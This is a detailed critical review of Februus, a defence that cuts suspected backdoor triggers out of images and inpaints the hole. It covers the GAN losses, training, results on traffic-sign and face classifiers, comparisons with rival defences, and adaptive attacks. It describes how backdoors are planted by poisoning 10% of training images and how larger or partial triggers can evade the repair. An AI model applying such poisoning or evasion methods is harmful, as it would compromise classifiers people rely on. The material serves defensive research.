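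The advantage does not extend to every column of the results, though. Giving equal weight to clean and triggered accuracy is appropriate when half of all signs carry a trigger. If only one sign in 10,000 does, moving from no defence to a threshold of 0.7 in the table above causes about 3,300 new errors on clean signs for each error it might prevent on a triggered sign. Selecting by the equal-weight average allows this change even though it would exceed the 2% budget. Februus can therefore have much lower clean accuracy under this selection than under the designers' rule, along with a much lower attack success rate.

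The selected result is also not a true upper limit for Februus, since the search covered only three values. It left out 0.5, which Doan and colleagues used for Belgian signs, and everything above 0.8, where the 2% budget would have placed the threshold for the German signs in the table.

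## How the hole is filled, and what the filling gets wrong

Doan and colleagues report a loss of up to 10% for images with an unfilled hole, five times what their calibration rule allows for the whole system. They do not say which of the four classifiers the figure comes from or how large the holes were, and since it is a maximum, the usual loss may be much smaller. The figure is the main argument for the second half of Februus. If the classifiers worked well on images with a grey patch, the defender would need neither a generative network nor the clean pictures to train it.

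### Why a blank patch changes the prediction

A convolutional network cannot skip a region, so its filters process the edges, corners and flat interior of a painted-over patch like any other content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by dividing ImageNet photographs into squares of 16×16 pixels and blacking them out one after another. The predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, soon changed, even when the least relevant squares were removed first. With half of each picture blacked out, many predictions fell into a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

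Changing the fill colour does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues found no good justification for treating black, random colours, noise or blur as neutral. They also tested LIME, which explains a prediction by switching off parts of an image, with eight fill colours. For the ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones would. The grey that Februus paints over the trigger is therefore probably not neutral for the classifier either, although it usually covers one compact region rather than scattered squares.

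Two remedies worked in these experiments. One was to retrain the network on images with half of their squares missing, but this is not an option for Februus, which leaves the model unchanged. The other was to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches, and leave out the patches under the hole. A defender with a vision transformer might not need a generator, but all the classifiers in the Februus experiments were convolutional.

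The hole must then be filled with something plausible. *An AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling Approach for Arbitrary Conditional Inference* (2026) shows how much accuracy a fill can recover in an easy case. The researchers trained a network on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, and it classified 99.14% of intact test digits correctly. They then cut 5×5-pixel squares out of the test digits at random positions, at six levels of severity. Without a fill, accuracy was 95.13% at the mildest level and 65.60% at the worst. With the holes filled by their generative model, it stayed between 96.6% and 98.8%. This case is easy because digits are simple and a random square often misses the strokes that matter, whereas on a clean image Februus cuts where the classifier's evidence is strongest.

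### A generator and two discriminators

The inpainting design comes from *Globally and Locally Consistent Image Completion* by Iizuka, Simo-Serra and Ishikawa (2017), a paper about removing unwanted objects from photographs. Its generator takes a picture with the hole painted over in one colour, along with a mask that marks the missing pixels, and returns a complete picture. It copies every pixel outside the hole from the input.

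The generator built by Iizuka and colleagues shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height, then enlarges it. The context encoder, an earlier inpainting network, compressed the picture much further, and the inpainting paper *EdgeConnect* (2019) attributes the context encoder's blurry results to that bottleneck. The generator's middle layers use dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between the points they read and so cover a wider area with the same number of weights. Each output pixel then depends on a region of 307×307 pixels. With ordinary filters the region would be 99×99 pixels, and a pixel in the middle of a larger hole would have only blank space to draw on.

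Two more networks, the discriminators, are used only in training, where they learn to tell real pictures from completed ones. The global discriminator receives the whole picture, and the local one receives a smaller patch centred on the hole. Iizuka and colleagues also trained versions without one or both discriminators. Without the local discriminator, the generator filled holes with large blurred areas. With only the local one, the textures looked more realistic but did not fit the rest of the scene.

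Februus keeps this division but changes how the discriminators work. In the original, a final layer merges the two outputs into one probability that the picture is real, while in Februus each discriminator has its own score and loss. The paper lists the layers of three of the classifiers but not those of the generator or discriminators, so it is unclear how closely the generator follows the original.

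### The loss for the discriminators

In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator outputs a probability. Once it separates real from generated pictures almost perfectly, that probability hardly changes when a generated picture improves slightly, so the generator gets little signal to learn from. Februus avoids this with a loss from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* by Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017). With this loss, the discriminator, called a critic, gives each picture a score with no upper or lower limit.

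Let $x$ be a real picture, $M$ the mask (1 inside the hole, 0 elsewhere), $G(x,M)$ the generator's output and $\tilde x=G(x,M)$ the filled picture. $D(\cdot)$ is the critic's score and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over pictures. Each critic has the loss

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\rVert_2-1\big)^2\Big],\qquad \hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)\tilde x$$

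Lowering the first two terms raises the critic's scores for real pictures and lowers its scores for filled ones. If the critic's score can change by at most one unit per unit of distance between two pictures, the largest possible gap between the two average scores equals the Earth-Mover distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn the distribution of filled pictures into the distribution of real ones, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

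The third term, the gradient penalty, approximately enforces that limit. The number $\epsilon$ is random between 0 and 1, so $\hat x$ is a random blend of a real and a filled picture. $\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the blend's pixels, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is its length, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for lengths other than 1. Gulrajani and colleagues penalise lengths below 1 as well as above because the best critic has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere along the lines between real and generated pictures.

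Suppose real pictures score 2.0 on average and filled ones 0.5, the gradient has length 1.2 at every blend, and $\lambda$ is 10. The loss is 0.5 − 2.0 + 10 × 0.2², or −1.1. A steeper critic could widen the gap between the scores, but at a gradient length of 1.5 the penalty would be 2.5 instead of 0.4.

The global critic computes this loss on whole pictures and the local critic on the masked region only. Februus could not have used the original discriminators unchanged, because they use batch normalisation, which makes the output for one picture depend on the others in the same batch. Gulrajani and colleagues point out that the penalty is not valid in that case.

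### The loss for the generator

A high score from the critics does not make a fill correct. The generator therefore also has a reconstruction loss, which compares its fill with the pixels that the mask hid:

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M\odot(G(x,M)-x)\rVert_2\big]$$

Multiplying by the mask removes errors outside the hole. The loss is the length of the remaining error vector, without squaring or averaging over pixels, although Doan and colleagues call it a mean squared error. Iizuka and colleagues use a similar loss that does square the length.

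The difference matters when the surroundings do not settle what belongs in the hole. Suppose a hole covers the first digit of a speed-limit sign, and of the signs that look the same otherwise, 60% show a 3 and 40% an 8. Let the two digits lie 10 units apart when measured pixel by pixel. The generator has to give the same fill for both, and its average loss depends on which fill that is:

| Fill | Average length of the error | Average squared length |
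|---|---|---|
| Always a 3 | 4.0 | 40 |
| A blend, 60% of a 3 and 40% of an 8 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Always an 8 | 6.0 | 60 |

The squared loss favours the blend, a grey smear that matches neither digit, while the unsquared loss favours a clean 3, which is wrong on 40% of the signs. When the hole could contain many things and none is in the majority, as with grass or hair, the unsquared loss also produces a blur. It is unclear whether the training code follows the loss's formula or its name.

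The critics are there to counter the blur, since a smear between two digits looks like no real sign. With the $\gamma$ that sets their influence, the generator's full loss is

$$L_{\text{generator}}=L_G-\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{global}}(\tilde x)]+\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{local}}(\tilde x)]\Big)$$

The generator lowers this loss by matching the hidden pixels and by producing fills that score highly. Doan and colleagues first write the part in brackets as the sum of the two critic losses, then reduce it to the form shown here. Taken literally, the sum has the wrong sign, because $L_D$ falls when filled pictures score badly. The reduced form agrees with the generator step of Gulrajani and colleagues.

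The value of $\gamma$ determines which error dominates, but the paper does not give it. When $\gamma$ is small, the loss penalizes blur only lightly, and when it is large, the loss does the same for a sharp but wrong digit that looks real.

### Training, step by step

The appendix to the Februus paper sets out the training procedure:

1. Draw a batch of real, unlabelled pictures. For each one, generate a mask with a random shape and position, and paint the masked area grey.
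2. Let the generator fill the grey areas.
3. Update both critics with $L_D$, using the real pictures and the filled ones.
4. Repeat these steps several times without changing the generator.
5. Draw a new batch with new masks, fill the holes, and update the generator once.
6. Start again, until the generator stops improving.

Training updates the critics several times per generator update because their scores approximate the Earth-Mover distance only when the critics are close to optimal for the current generator. Gulrajani and colleagues use five critic updates per generator update and a $\lambda$ of 10. Doan and colleagues give symbols for both settings but no values.

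The training masks are random because the defender does not know the trigger's size, shape or position. Doan and colleagues use several masks of different sizes, which also prepares the generator for a trigger in more than one piece. When Februus is in use, the mask comes from the removal step instead. On a clean picture, the holes it makes usually fall on the object, while random holes often fall on sky or wall. A generator can therefore have a low average loss over random holes and still fill holes on the object badly.

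GANs are known to be hard to train, and *HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a rival defence that works during the classifier's training, lists this among the limitations of Februus. The Wasserstein loss helps. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small ImageNet pictures, once with the standard GAN loss and once with their Wasserstein loss. At a moderate threshold for picture quality, 110 designs succeeded with both losses, 88 only with the Wasserstein loss and one only with the standard loss. At a stricter threshold, 90 of the 200 failed with both. These networks generated pictures from random noise and did not repair existing ones, so the figures are only a rough guide.

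Iizuka and colleagues stabilised their training differently, by training the generator for 90,000 rounds on the reconstruction loss alone, then the discriminators for 10,000 rounds, and then all three networks together until round 500,000. They call this pretraining critical, but the Februus procedure does not include it. They also had 8,097,967 training pictures and needed about two months on a machine with four graphics cards, whereas Doan and colleagues had 4,591 pictures of Belgian traffic signs. A small collection can be enough to adapt a generator already trained to fill holes, as Iizuka and colleagues did for building façades with 550 pictures. However, Doan and colleagues do not describe starting from a generator trained elsewhere.

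### If the training pictures contain triggers

Doan and colleagues say the clean unlabelled pictures that the generator needs are cheap. Ali and colleagues agree that not needing labels makes the requirement easier to meet, but consider unrestricted access to a comprehensive clean dataset hard to achieve in practice. How easily a defender can get clean pictures depends on where the classifier came from. A customer who supplied the training pictures and only outsourced the computing still has the originals, but someone who downloads a finished model may have to collect pictures from the same public sources that the attacker used.

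The Februus experiments did not test a generator trained on poisoned pictures, but the losses suggest how one would behave. Doan and colleagues put triggers on 10% of the classifiers' training pictures. If the defender trained the generator on that same set and a random mask covered a whole sticker, the rest of the picture would look much like the 90% without stickers, so the best guess would be an ordinary sign. A squared loss might leave a faint trace of the sticker's yellow.

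If a training mask covers only part of a sticker, the reconstruction loss teaches the generator to complete the sticker from the visible part. The critics would not penalize this, since their real pictures also contain stickers. In use, a removal threshold that is too high can leave a strip of the trigger outside the hole, and the generator would then paint the rest of the trigger back in.

A generator trained on clean pictures has not learned the trigger. But if a strip of the trigger is left at the edge of the hole, the generator can still extend the strip's colour into the hole, which might be enough to activate a backdoor that responds to partial triggers.

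### Blur, seams and invented details

The reconstruction loss typically blurs the filled region. This matters most where a class depends on fine detail, such as the digits on a sign or the area around a person's eyes.

Seams appear where the fill meets the untouched picture. Iizuka and colleagues noticed that their fills sometimes differed slightly in colour from the surroundings, so they added a final step to blend the two. Doan and colleagues do not describe such a step. The experiments with blacked-out squares suggest that a convolutional network can react to the shape of a removed region, so a faint outline may affect it even if it doesn't bother a person. The local critic should reduce seams only if its input includes some of the surroundings. In the original design, that input is a patch centred on the hole that can extend beyond it, but in Februus it is described as the region under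 the mask, which would not include the border.

A fill can also look convincing and be wrong, as when a realistic nose doesn't match the person's own. When Iizuka and colleagues showed ten people completed and real faces, the participants judged 77.0% of the completed faces and 96.5% of the real ones to be real. None of the Februus losses uses the picture's class, so only the reconstruction loss pushes the fill to preserve a person's identity.

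In *Generative Face Completion* (2017), the researchers tested face recognition by hiding part of a face, filling it in, and searching a gallery for pictures of the same person. Their fills led to better matches than random noise or a generator trained only on the reconstruction loss, but much worse matches than the original faces, especially when the hidden area was large. In *Does Generative Face Completion Help Face Recognition?* (2019), Mathai, Masi and AbdAlmageed rendered three-dimensional objects onto faces and then removed them by inpainting, which also restored recognition only partially.

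In the Februus experiments, by contrast, accuracy on repaired faces was almost the same as on untouched ones. The holes may have been smaller or less important, since a flag on a shirt doesn't cover any of the face. The generator was also trained on the classifier's training set, which shows the same 170 people as the test set, so it could learn how a particular person's mouth looks and paint it in based on that person's eyes. A generator trained on strangers, such as faces from the internet, would have to guess. A company could get the same advantage for a door scanner by training the generator on photographs of its own employees, but would have to retrain it as people joined.

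Some content is hard for any generator of this type to fill in. Iizuka and colleagues report that theirs failed most often on partly hidden people and animals. In one example, it continued the trees in the background instead of completing a boy's head. It also had trouble with holes at the edge of a picture, where it has information from only one side. A trigger worn on clothing may well be near the lower edge of a portrait, although a mistake there is less likely to change who the classifier recognises.

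### When the trigger is large

An attacker who knows about the generator can use a larger trigger, which leaves a larger hole that is harder to fill. Doan and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs by enlarging the Post-it note. Accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the picture (about 12×12 of the 32×32 pixels). At 25% (16×16 pixels), accuracy was 80.61%, compared with 96.64% on repaired signs in the main experiment. With a note that size, the attack succeeded on 1.93% of the signs, and with smaller notes it succeeded on none.

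If both percentages refer to the same signs, about 17.5% of those signs got neither the correct label nor the attacker's. So nine out of ten errors did not produce the attacker's label, but an attacker who only wants the car to miss the stop sign would still succeed about one time in five.

The paper's comparison with other defences presents this result more favourably. It lists 96.64% accuracy, 0.00% attack success and the ability to block 16×16-pixel triggers for Februus, but omits the 80.61% figure. Februus still compares well on trigger size, because Neural Cleanse, which looks for triggers inside the model, reportedly detects them only up to 8×8 pixels.

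The generator may not cause all of the loss in accuracy. A note that covers a quarter of the picture hides part of the sign, and if the hidden part is the digit that distinguishes two speed limits, nobody can recover it. Separating the two causes would require a clean classifier's accuracy on signs with a harmless patch of the same size, or on the same signs with the original pixels restored, but Doan and colleagues report neither.

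Februus argues that such an attack is hard to carry out because people would notice a note that size. That is a fair point for a face scanner with a guard next to it, but a weaker one for a road sign, where the note only has to stay up until the car has passed and passers-by may take it for vandalism. Februus also attributes the loss to the difficulty of reconstructing a large region, which agrees with the limits that Iizuka and colleagues describe for large holes. Ali and colleagues argue that if the trigger were a pattern spread over the whole picture, the heatmap would mark so much of the image that the generator could not rebuild it.

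### When the trigger has two pieces

The designers also tested Februus on the face classifier with a trigger made of separate pieces, which forces Februus to repair several regions at once. Their illustrated example has two pieces. With Februus, attack success fell from 100% to 0.32%, and the classifier recognised 91.42% of triggered faces and 91.36% of clean ones. Without Februus, it recognised 91.81% of clean faces.

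The 0.32% attack success rate is higher than in the main experiment on faces, where no attack succeeded, but it would be only about 40 of the 12,322 test faces. Clean accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, well within the 2% budget. The test shows that the heatmap can mark two places in one picture and that the generator can fill both. But it covers only one classifier, and both pieces led to the same target class. The total area of the holes probably limits the generator more than their number does, so two small stickers on a large portrait are an easier task than one note covering a quarter of a traffic sign.

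### What accuracy alone can't separate

Doan and colleagues show a few repaired pictures but measure repair quality only by the classifier's accuracy. They do not report how far the filled pixels are from the originals and, unlike Iizuka and colleagues, did not ask people to judge the pictures. Some newer systems measure repair artifacts separately.

Accuracy is a sensible measure for a system whose only purpose is correct classification, and similarity to the original would be a poor substitute. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) compares several ways of filling missing pixels in pictures of clothing and CIFAR10 photographs. The fills closest to the original did not always lead to the best classification. Small errors in every pixel can leave the label unchanged, while a single wrong stroke in an otherwise accurate fill can turn a 3 into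 an 8.

A single accuracy figure mixes the effects of incomplete removal, the loss of real content and the artifacts of the fill. It also does not show how much the generator contributes. Measuring that would require running the same classifier on the same holes with different fills (plain grey, a blur of the surroundings, and the full generator). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the choice of inpainter or blur has important consequences and might cause new problems. The only published hint for Februus is the loss of up to 10% without any fill. Comparing fills would take little work with the released code. Testing a generator with only one critic would take more, because the release lacks the training code.

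Doan and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the fill. One is to train the generator on more unlabelled pictures. The other is to use labelled pictures and add a loss term that rewards fills the classifier labels correctly. The second would link the fill to the picture's class, which the current method does not do, but it would lose the advantage of not needing labels.

The second proposal also has a risk that they do not discuss, because its loss would use the suspect classifier. On pictures that really belong to the attacker's target class, anything resembling the trigger makes the backdoored classifier very confident in the right answer. Training could therefore teach the generator to paint trigger-like patterns into speed-limit signs. If it then mistook a damaged stop sign for a speed-limit sign, it would add the pattern there as well. A defender could avoid this by using a classifier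 from another source, if one is available and has no backdoor with the same trigger.

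## The designers' results on traffic signs, faces and small photographs

Doan and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier for each of four image datasets and ran Februus on the test images. Februus cut the attack's success rate on triggered images from 100% to at most 0.25%. On clean images, accuracy barely fell for faces and small photographs, but the traffic-sign classifiers made about 50% more errors.

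### The four tasks

| Dataset | Size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images | Network | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | flower, 8×8 pixels |
| GTSRB | 32×32 | 43 | 35,288 | 12,630 | 7 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | Post-it note |
| BTSR | 224×224 | 62 | 4,591 | 2,534 | ResNet18 | flower, 32×32 pixels |
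| VGGFace2 | 224×224 | 170 | 48,498 | 12,322 | VGG-16 | flag sticker on a T-shirt, star-shaped tattoo on the face |

The flower and the Post-it note come from *BadNets*, and the face triggers are the designers' own. In the photographs, the flower made the classifier label the image "horse", and on both kinds of sign the target label was a speed limit. In one face example, the classifier identifies a man with a flag sticker as a female singer.

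The VGGFace2 collection has 3.3 million pictures of more than 9,000 people, too many for a single user to train on. Doan and colleagues therefore picked 170 people. As a small organisation would, they took a network that someone else had already trained on faces, froze its first ten layers and retrained the other six. They used only clean pictures in the first five of the fifteen training rounds.

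The designers planted each backdoor by putting the trigger on 10% of the training images and changing those images' labels to the target class. This altered 5,000 photographs, about 3,500 German signs, about 460 Belgian signs and about 4,850 faces. The resulting classifiers were no worse than clean ones on ordinary images. In an earlier version of the paper, the backdoored networks scored 0.02 to 0.41 percentage points higher than networks trained without a backdoor, probably by chance.

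Doan and colleagues call the triggers physical because they depict objects that a person could place in a real scene. In the experiments, software stamped the triggers onto existing pictures for both training and testing. Flags appear on the left or right of a shirt, and the flower sits in the lower right corner of a photograph or in the middle of a sign. Februus makes no assumption about where a trigger is, so varying the position is a fair test of the removal step.

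### Attack success and triggered accuracy

The earlier version of the paper gives this set of results:

| Dataset | Attack success without Februus | Attack success with Februus | Triggered accuracy with Februus | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.53% | 90.18% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 0.00% | 96.48% | 96.77% | 95.56% |
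| BTSR | 100% | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 0.00% | 91.76% | 91.86% | 91.74% |

The published version has the same attack success rates but changes some of the accuracies. For German signs, clean accuracy falls further, from 96.78% to 95.13%, while triggered accuracy is slightly higher, at 96.64%. For faces, clean accuracy with Februus is 91.79%.

The paper's main results table compares accuracy on clean images before Februus with accuracy on triggered images after it. A second table, which lists the two kinds of image separately, makes this clear. For German signs in the earlier version, the main table's figures were 96.77% and 96.48%, and the 0.3-point difference is easy to misread as the accuracy lost by using the defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.2 points in that version and by 1.65 in the published one.

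Clean accuracy without a defence is a good baseline for Februus's accuracy on triggered images, because it is roughly the best that a repair could achieve. Without Februus, the classifier sends every triggered image to the target class, so its accuracy on those images is useless as a baseline. Februus came within half a percentage point of clean accuracy on all four datasets, which is strong evidence that the repair restores the true label when the trigger is a small sticker. The comparison does not show how the repair affects images without a trigger.

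The 0.12% attack success rate on Belgian signs is three images out of 2,534. No attack succeeded on German signs or faces. Each of those test sets has more than 12,000 images, so a true success rate above about 0.025% would probably have produced at least one success.

Three of the four rates are lower than one would expect even from a classifier with no backdoor, which should put some images in the target class by mistake. The face classifier misread about 1,015 repaired faces. If those errors were spread evenly over the 169 wrong names, about six would have gone to the attacker's target, but the reported number is zero. The same calculation gives about ten accidental hits on German signs, where the reported number is also zero, and about 110 on CIFAR10, where it is roughly 25.

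Errors are not spread evenly across classes, so the target classes may be ones the classifiers rarely choose by mistake. Doan and colleagues may also have counted only some of the images, for example those the classifier gets right without a trigger. Either way, accidental hits on the target class would make Februus look slightly worse than it is, so the conclusion that it stops these attacks is safe. The zeros are less useful for comparing two defences that both score below 1%, because at that level the counting method can affect the score as much as the defence does.

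### What the repair costs clean images

According to the abstract, Februus causes "no loss of performance for benign or Trojaned inputs". The next table gives the clean accuracies as numbers of test images, using the published figures for signs and faces and the earlier figures for CIFAR10.

| Dataset | Drop in clean accuracy | Errors without Februus | Errors with Februus | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
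| CIFAR10 | 0.35 points | 947 | 982 | 35 |
| GTSRB | 1.65 points | 407 | 615 | 208 |
| BTSR | 1.44 points | 75 | about 111 | about 36 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.07 points | 1,003 | 1,012 | 9 |

For faces the claim holds. Nine images out of 12,322 is within what chance could produce, since the repair changes some wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse. For CIFAR10 the loss is small. For German signs the claim is wrong. Errors rose by 51%, and chance cannot explain 208 extra errors. Even if Februus had changed 500 answers from right to wrong or back, the random variation in the net number would be only about 22. On Belgian signs, errors rose by almost half. (The count there is approximate because 95.60% of 2,534 is not a whole number of images, perhaps because the designers averaged over batches.)

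The 1.65-point drop from 96.78% accuracy means the classifier misreads about one sign in 21 instead of one in 31. Doan and colleagues describe the differences on clean inputs as "extremely small variations". The drop seems small relative to overall accuracy, but someone who installs a sign classifier cares about its errors.

The good result on faces may also be specific to one classifier. The earlier version of the paper includes a second face network, with a larger trigger, whose clean accuracy fell from 91.87% to 90.77%, about 136 images. The images and the network design were the same, so the difference must come from the retrained weights, the threshold or the generator. A later test on faces by another research group also gave a different result.

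### Why clean signs can do worse than signs with a sticker

With Februus, the classifier read German signs more accurately when they had the attacker's Post-it note on them (96.64%) than when they were clean (95.13%), a gap equivalent to about 190 test images. On Belgian signs, the gap was 1.38 points in the same direction, or about 35 images.

The likely reason is that the method cuts out the sticker when there is one, and the evidence for the correct label when there is not. This explanation is inferred from how the method works, and the designers did not test it.

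The other two datasets do not show the same gap. Triggered and clean faces scored almost the same (91.76% and 91.74%), and triggered CIFAR10 photographs scored slightly worse than clean ones, by ten images. If removing the evidence for the true label always did harm, clean faces should have scored lower, because the hottest part of a clean face's heatmap is presumably the eyes or another feature that identifies the person.

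A hole in a picture probably does less harm when the rest of the picture holds more clues. A horse with its head missing can still be recognised by its legs. A face has many features, and the generator had trained on the same people. A speed limit sign has little left to identify it once its digit is gone. Results on the Belgian signs may also have suffered because their threshold was the lowest of the four, which makes the holes larger, and because their generator had the fewest training pictures.

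Another possible explanation is that the triggered set was easier to classify than the clean set. Testers normally leave the target class out of the triggered set, because an image that already belongs to that class cannot be attacked. If the designers did this when measuring triggered accuracy too, and the target class was a hard one, the remaining images would be easier on average. The target on German signs was a speed limit, and speed limit signs are easy to confuse with one another.

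That could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. Suppose all 43 classes had the same number of images and clean accuracy on the other 42 was 96.64%. Accuracy on clean signs in the target class would then have to be only about 32% to bring overall clean accuracy down to 95.13%. If the target class made up 6% of the images, with the same accuracy on the other classes, its accuracy would have to be about 72%, which is less implausible.

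A tester could separate the explanations by running Februus on the same signs with and without the sticker, leaving out the target class. They could then repeat the test on the signs without the sticker, using holes of the same size in random places. If the random holes did much less damage than the ones placed using Grad-CAM, the loss would come from cutting out the evidence. With the released code, this would take little more than a change to the mask.

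### Running time

On one NVIDIA RTX 2080, an ordinary consumer graphics card, Februus added these average times per image, measured over 100 images:

| Dataset | Time per image |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 6.32 ms |
| GTSRB | 8.01 ms |
| BTSR | 6.49 ms |
| VGGFace2 | 29.86 ms |

Image size does not determine the processing time. Belgian signs have 49 times as many pixels as German ones but took less time, and faces took more than four times as long as Belgian signs of the same size. If the generators for the two tasks are similar, most of the extra 23 milliseconds must come from the classifier. The removal step runs the classifier forwards and partly backwards to draw the heatmap, and the VGG-16 used for faces is a much heavier network than the ResNet18 used for Belgian signs. Overhead should therefore grow with the size of the classifier.

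Doan and colleagues compare these times with a limit of about 100 milliseconds for a self-driving car. A German sign takes 8 milliseconds, well within the limit, and a car at 60 km/h travels about 13 centimetres in that time. But the car must also find the sign in the camera picture, decide what to do and act within the same limit. Five signs at a junction would take 40 milliseconds if the system repaired them one after another. Processing them together would be faster, but the paper's figures are for single images. They are also averages, and a safety assessment would also need the slowest cases.

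For a face scanner at a door, 30 milliseconds is too short for anyone to notice.

### The comparison with rival defences

The paper's table of rival defences lists five systems next to Februus. Three of them only detect attacks, so the table gives no accuracy after a repair. The other two, *Neural Cleanse* and *DeepInspect*, look for a backdoor inside the model and then retrain the model to ignore it. All the figures are for German signs:

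| Defence | Attack success, as listed | Accuracy, as listed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect | 3% | 97.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.14% | 92.91% |
| Februus | 0.00% | 96.64% |

Doan and colleagues took the results for competing defences from the papers that introduced them, rather than running those defences. Those papers used other networks and a different trigger, a white square of 4×4 pixels in the corner of the picture, so small differences between the results are meaningless. Several of the numbers are also not comparable for other reasons.

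The accuracy given for Februus is its accuracy on images with the trigger, while the figures for DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse are the retrained models' accuracy on clean images. On clean images, Februus scores 95.13%, which is 2 points below DeepInspect and 2.2 points above Neural Cleanse.

The row for DeepInspect also combines two experiments. *DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, assumes the defender has no clean images. Its system reconstructs training images from the model, trains a generator to produce possible triggers for each class, and flags a class if its trigger is unusually small. It then retrains the model on reconstructed images, adding the recovered triggers to some of them while keeping the correct labels. On German signs, this raised clean accuracy from 96.1% to 97.1% and cut attack success from 98.9% to 8.8%. The 3% comes from a separate remark that attack success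 could fall to about that level if the defender had clean data, and the paper gives no accuracy for that case.

Doan and colleagues knew this, since the earlier version of their paper mentions both the 8% and the 3%. Using the 3% favours DeepInspect, and it is also fair because Februus needs clean images too. But the 97.1% accuracy listed for DeepInspect comes from the experiment without clean data. The note under the table, which describes the rivals' accuracies as those of models retrained on clean labelled data, is therefore wrong about that figure.

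The table gives an unflattering result for *Neural Cleanse*. The defence searches for the smallest pattern that sends images to a given class, and its designers tried several ways of using that pattern. In one, they retrained the model for a single round on a tenth of the training data, with the recovered pattern on a fifth of those images. Clean accuracy on German signs fell from 96.51% to 92.91%, the largest loss among their models and the result that Doan and colleagues quote. In another, they deleted the neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded most to the pattern. This brought attack success below 1% on all four models with *BadNets*-style backdoors, including the German sign model, and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. The pruned sign classifier therefore kept more than 95.7% accuracy, which is higher than Februus's accuracy on clean signs.

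Here are the same three defences with clean accuracy throughout:

| Defence | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, retraining | 96.51% | 92.91% | 97.40% | 0.14% |
| *Neural Cleanse*, pruning the last convolutional layer | 96.51% | above 95.7% | 97.40% | below 1% |
| Chen and colleagues, without clean data | 96.1% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 8.8% |
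| Doan and colleagues | 96.78% | 95.13% | 100% | 0.00% |

Februus still has the lowest attack success rate, but it no longer has a clear lead in accuracy, and pruning the model comes close on both measures.

The claim about trigger size is also doubtful. According to the table, Neural Cleanse cannot detect triggers larger than 8×8 pixels, but its designers put the limit at 14×14, or 19% of the image, for German traffic signs. The lower number may come from Chen and colleagues, who found that Neural Cleanse missed triggers of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels. They may have weakened it by running it on images reconstructed from the model instead of the clean images it was designed for. Their own detector found the backdoor at every size in the same experiment, so Februus was not the only defence that could handle a 16×16 trigger, although detecting a backdoor is easier than restoring the right answer.

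The practical advantages of Februus, such as needing no retraining, do not depend on these numbers. To show that it is also more accurate than other defences, someone would have to test them all on the same backdoored model with the same trigger. The ten networks the designers released would be a reasonable starting point.

### Strong backdoors and pasted stickers

All four main experiments used a strong attack, in which one training image in ten carried the trigger and the finished backdoor worked every time. Doan and colleagues point out that a more successful trigger influences the network more and so is easier to find, which makes a 100% success rate the easiest case for the heatmap. These experiments do not cover weaker attacks. An attacker who poisoned 1% of the images might get a backdoor that works only 70% of the time, which is still dangerous on a road, and its trigger might not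 stand out as clearly from the rest of the picture.

The results also cannot show how well Februus works on a real sticker photographed by a camera. Pasting gives the trigger the same colours and sharp edges in every picture, just as in training. A paper note on a real sign fades, catches the sun, curls at the corners and looks skewed from the side of the road. From far away it may cover only two or three pixels. These changes can weaken the attack, which leaves less to defend against. But the note may still be strong enough to change the label while sharing the heatmap with other parts of the sign. A threshold chosen on clean, sharp pictures might then leave part of the note in the image.

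Gu and colleagues photographed a Post-it note on a real stop sign to test an attack, without any defence. Their network also had to find the sign in the street scene, whereas the Februus classifiers received pictures already cropped to a single sign. In a car, the crop would vary from frame to frame, and so would the position of the hole and the quality of the fill. Photographing some signs at several distances and times of day, with and without a printed sticker, would be an inexpensive way to settle whether Februus still works under these conditions. The photographs without the sticker matter as much as the others, because dirt, shadows and faded paint could change where Februus cuts on a sign that has no trigger.

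## The designers' own attacks on Februus

In the main experiments, the attacker planted each backdoor without accounting for Februus. A real attacker could read the paper and download the code first, so Doan and colleagues ran further attacks. Some used several triggers, or a trigger that works only on certain people. Others tried to distort the heatmap that Februus uses to decide where to cut.

### Why the attacker should know the defence

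*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who exploits knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. The paper concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model, but the same standard makes sense for backdoors.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a long-standing rule in cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. Februus has few such secrets. Its method and code are public, and an attacker who trained the classifier could run the designers' calibration rule on it and get roughly the defender's removal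 threshold. Keeping the generator's weights private doesn't help if the trigger survives the removal step.

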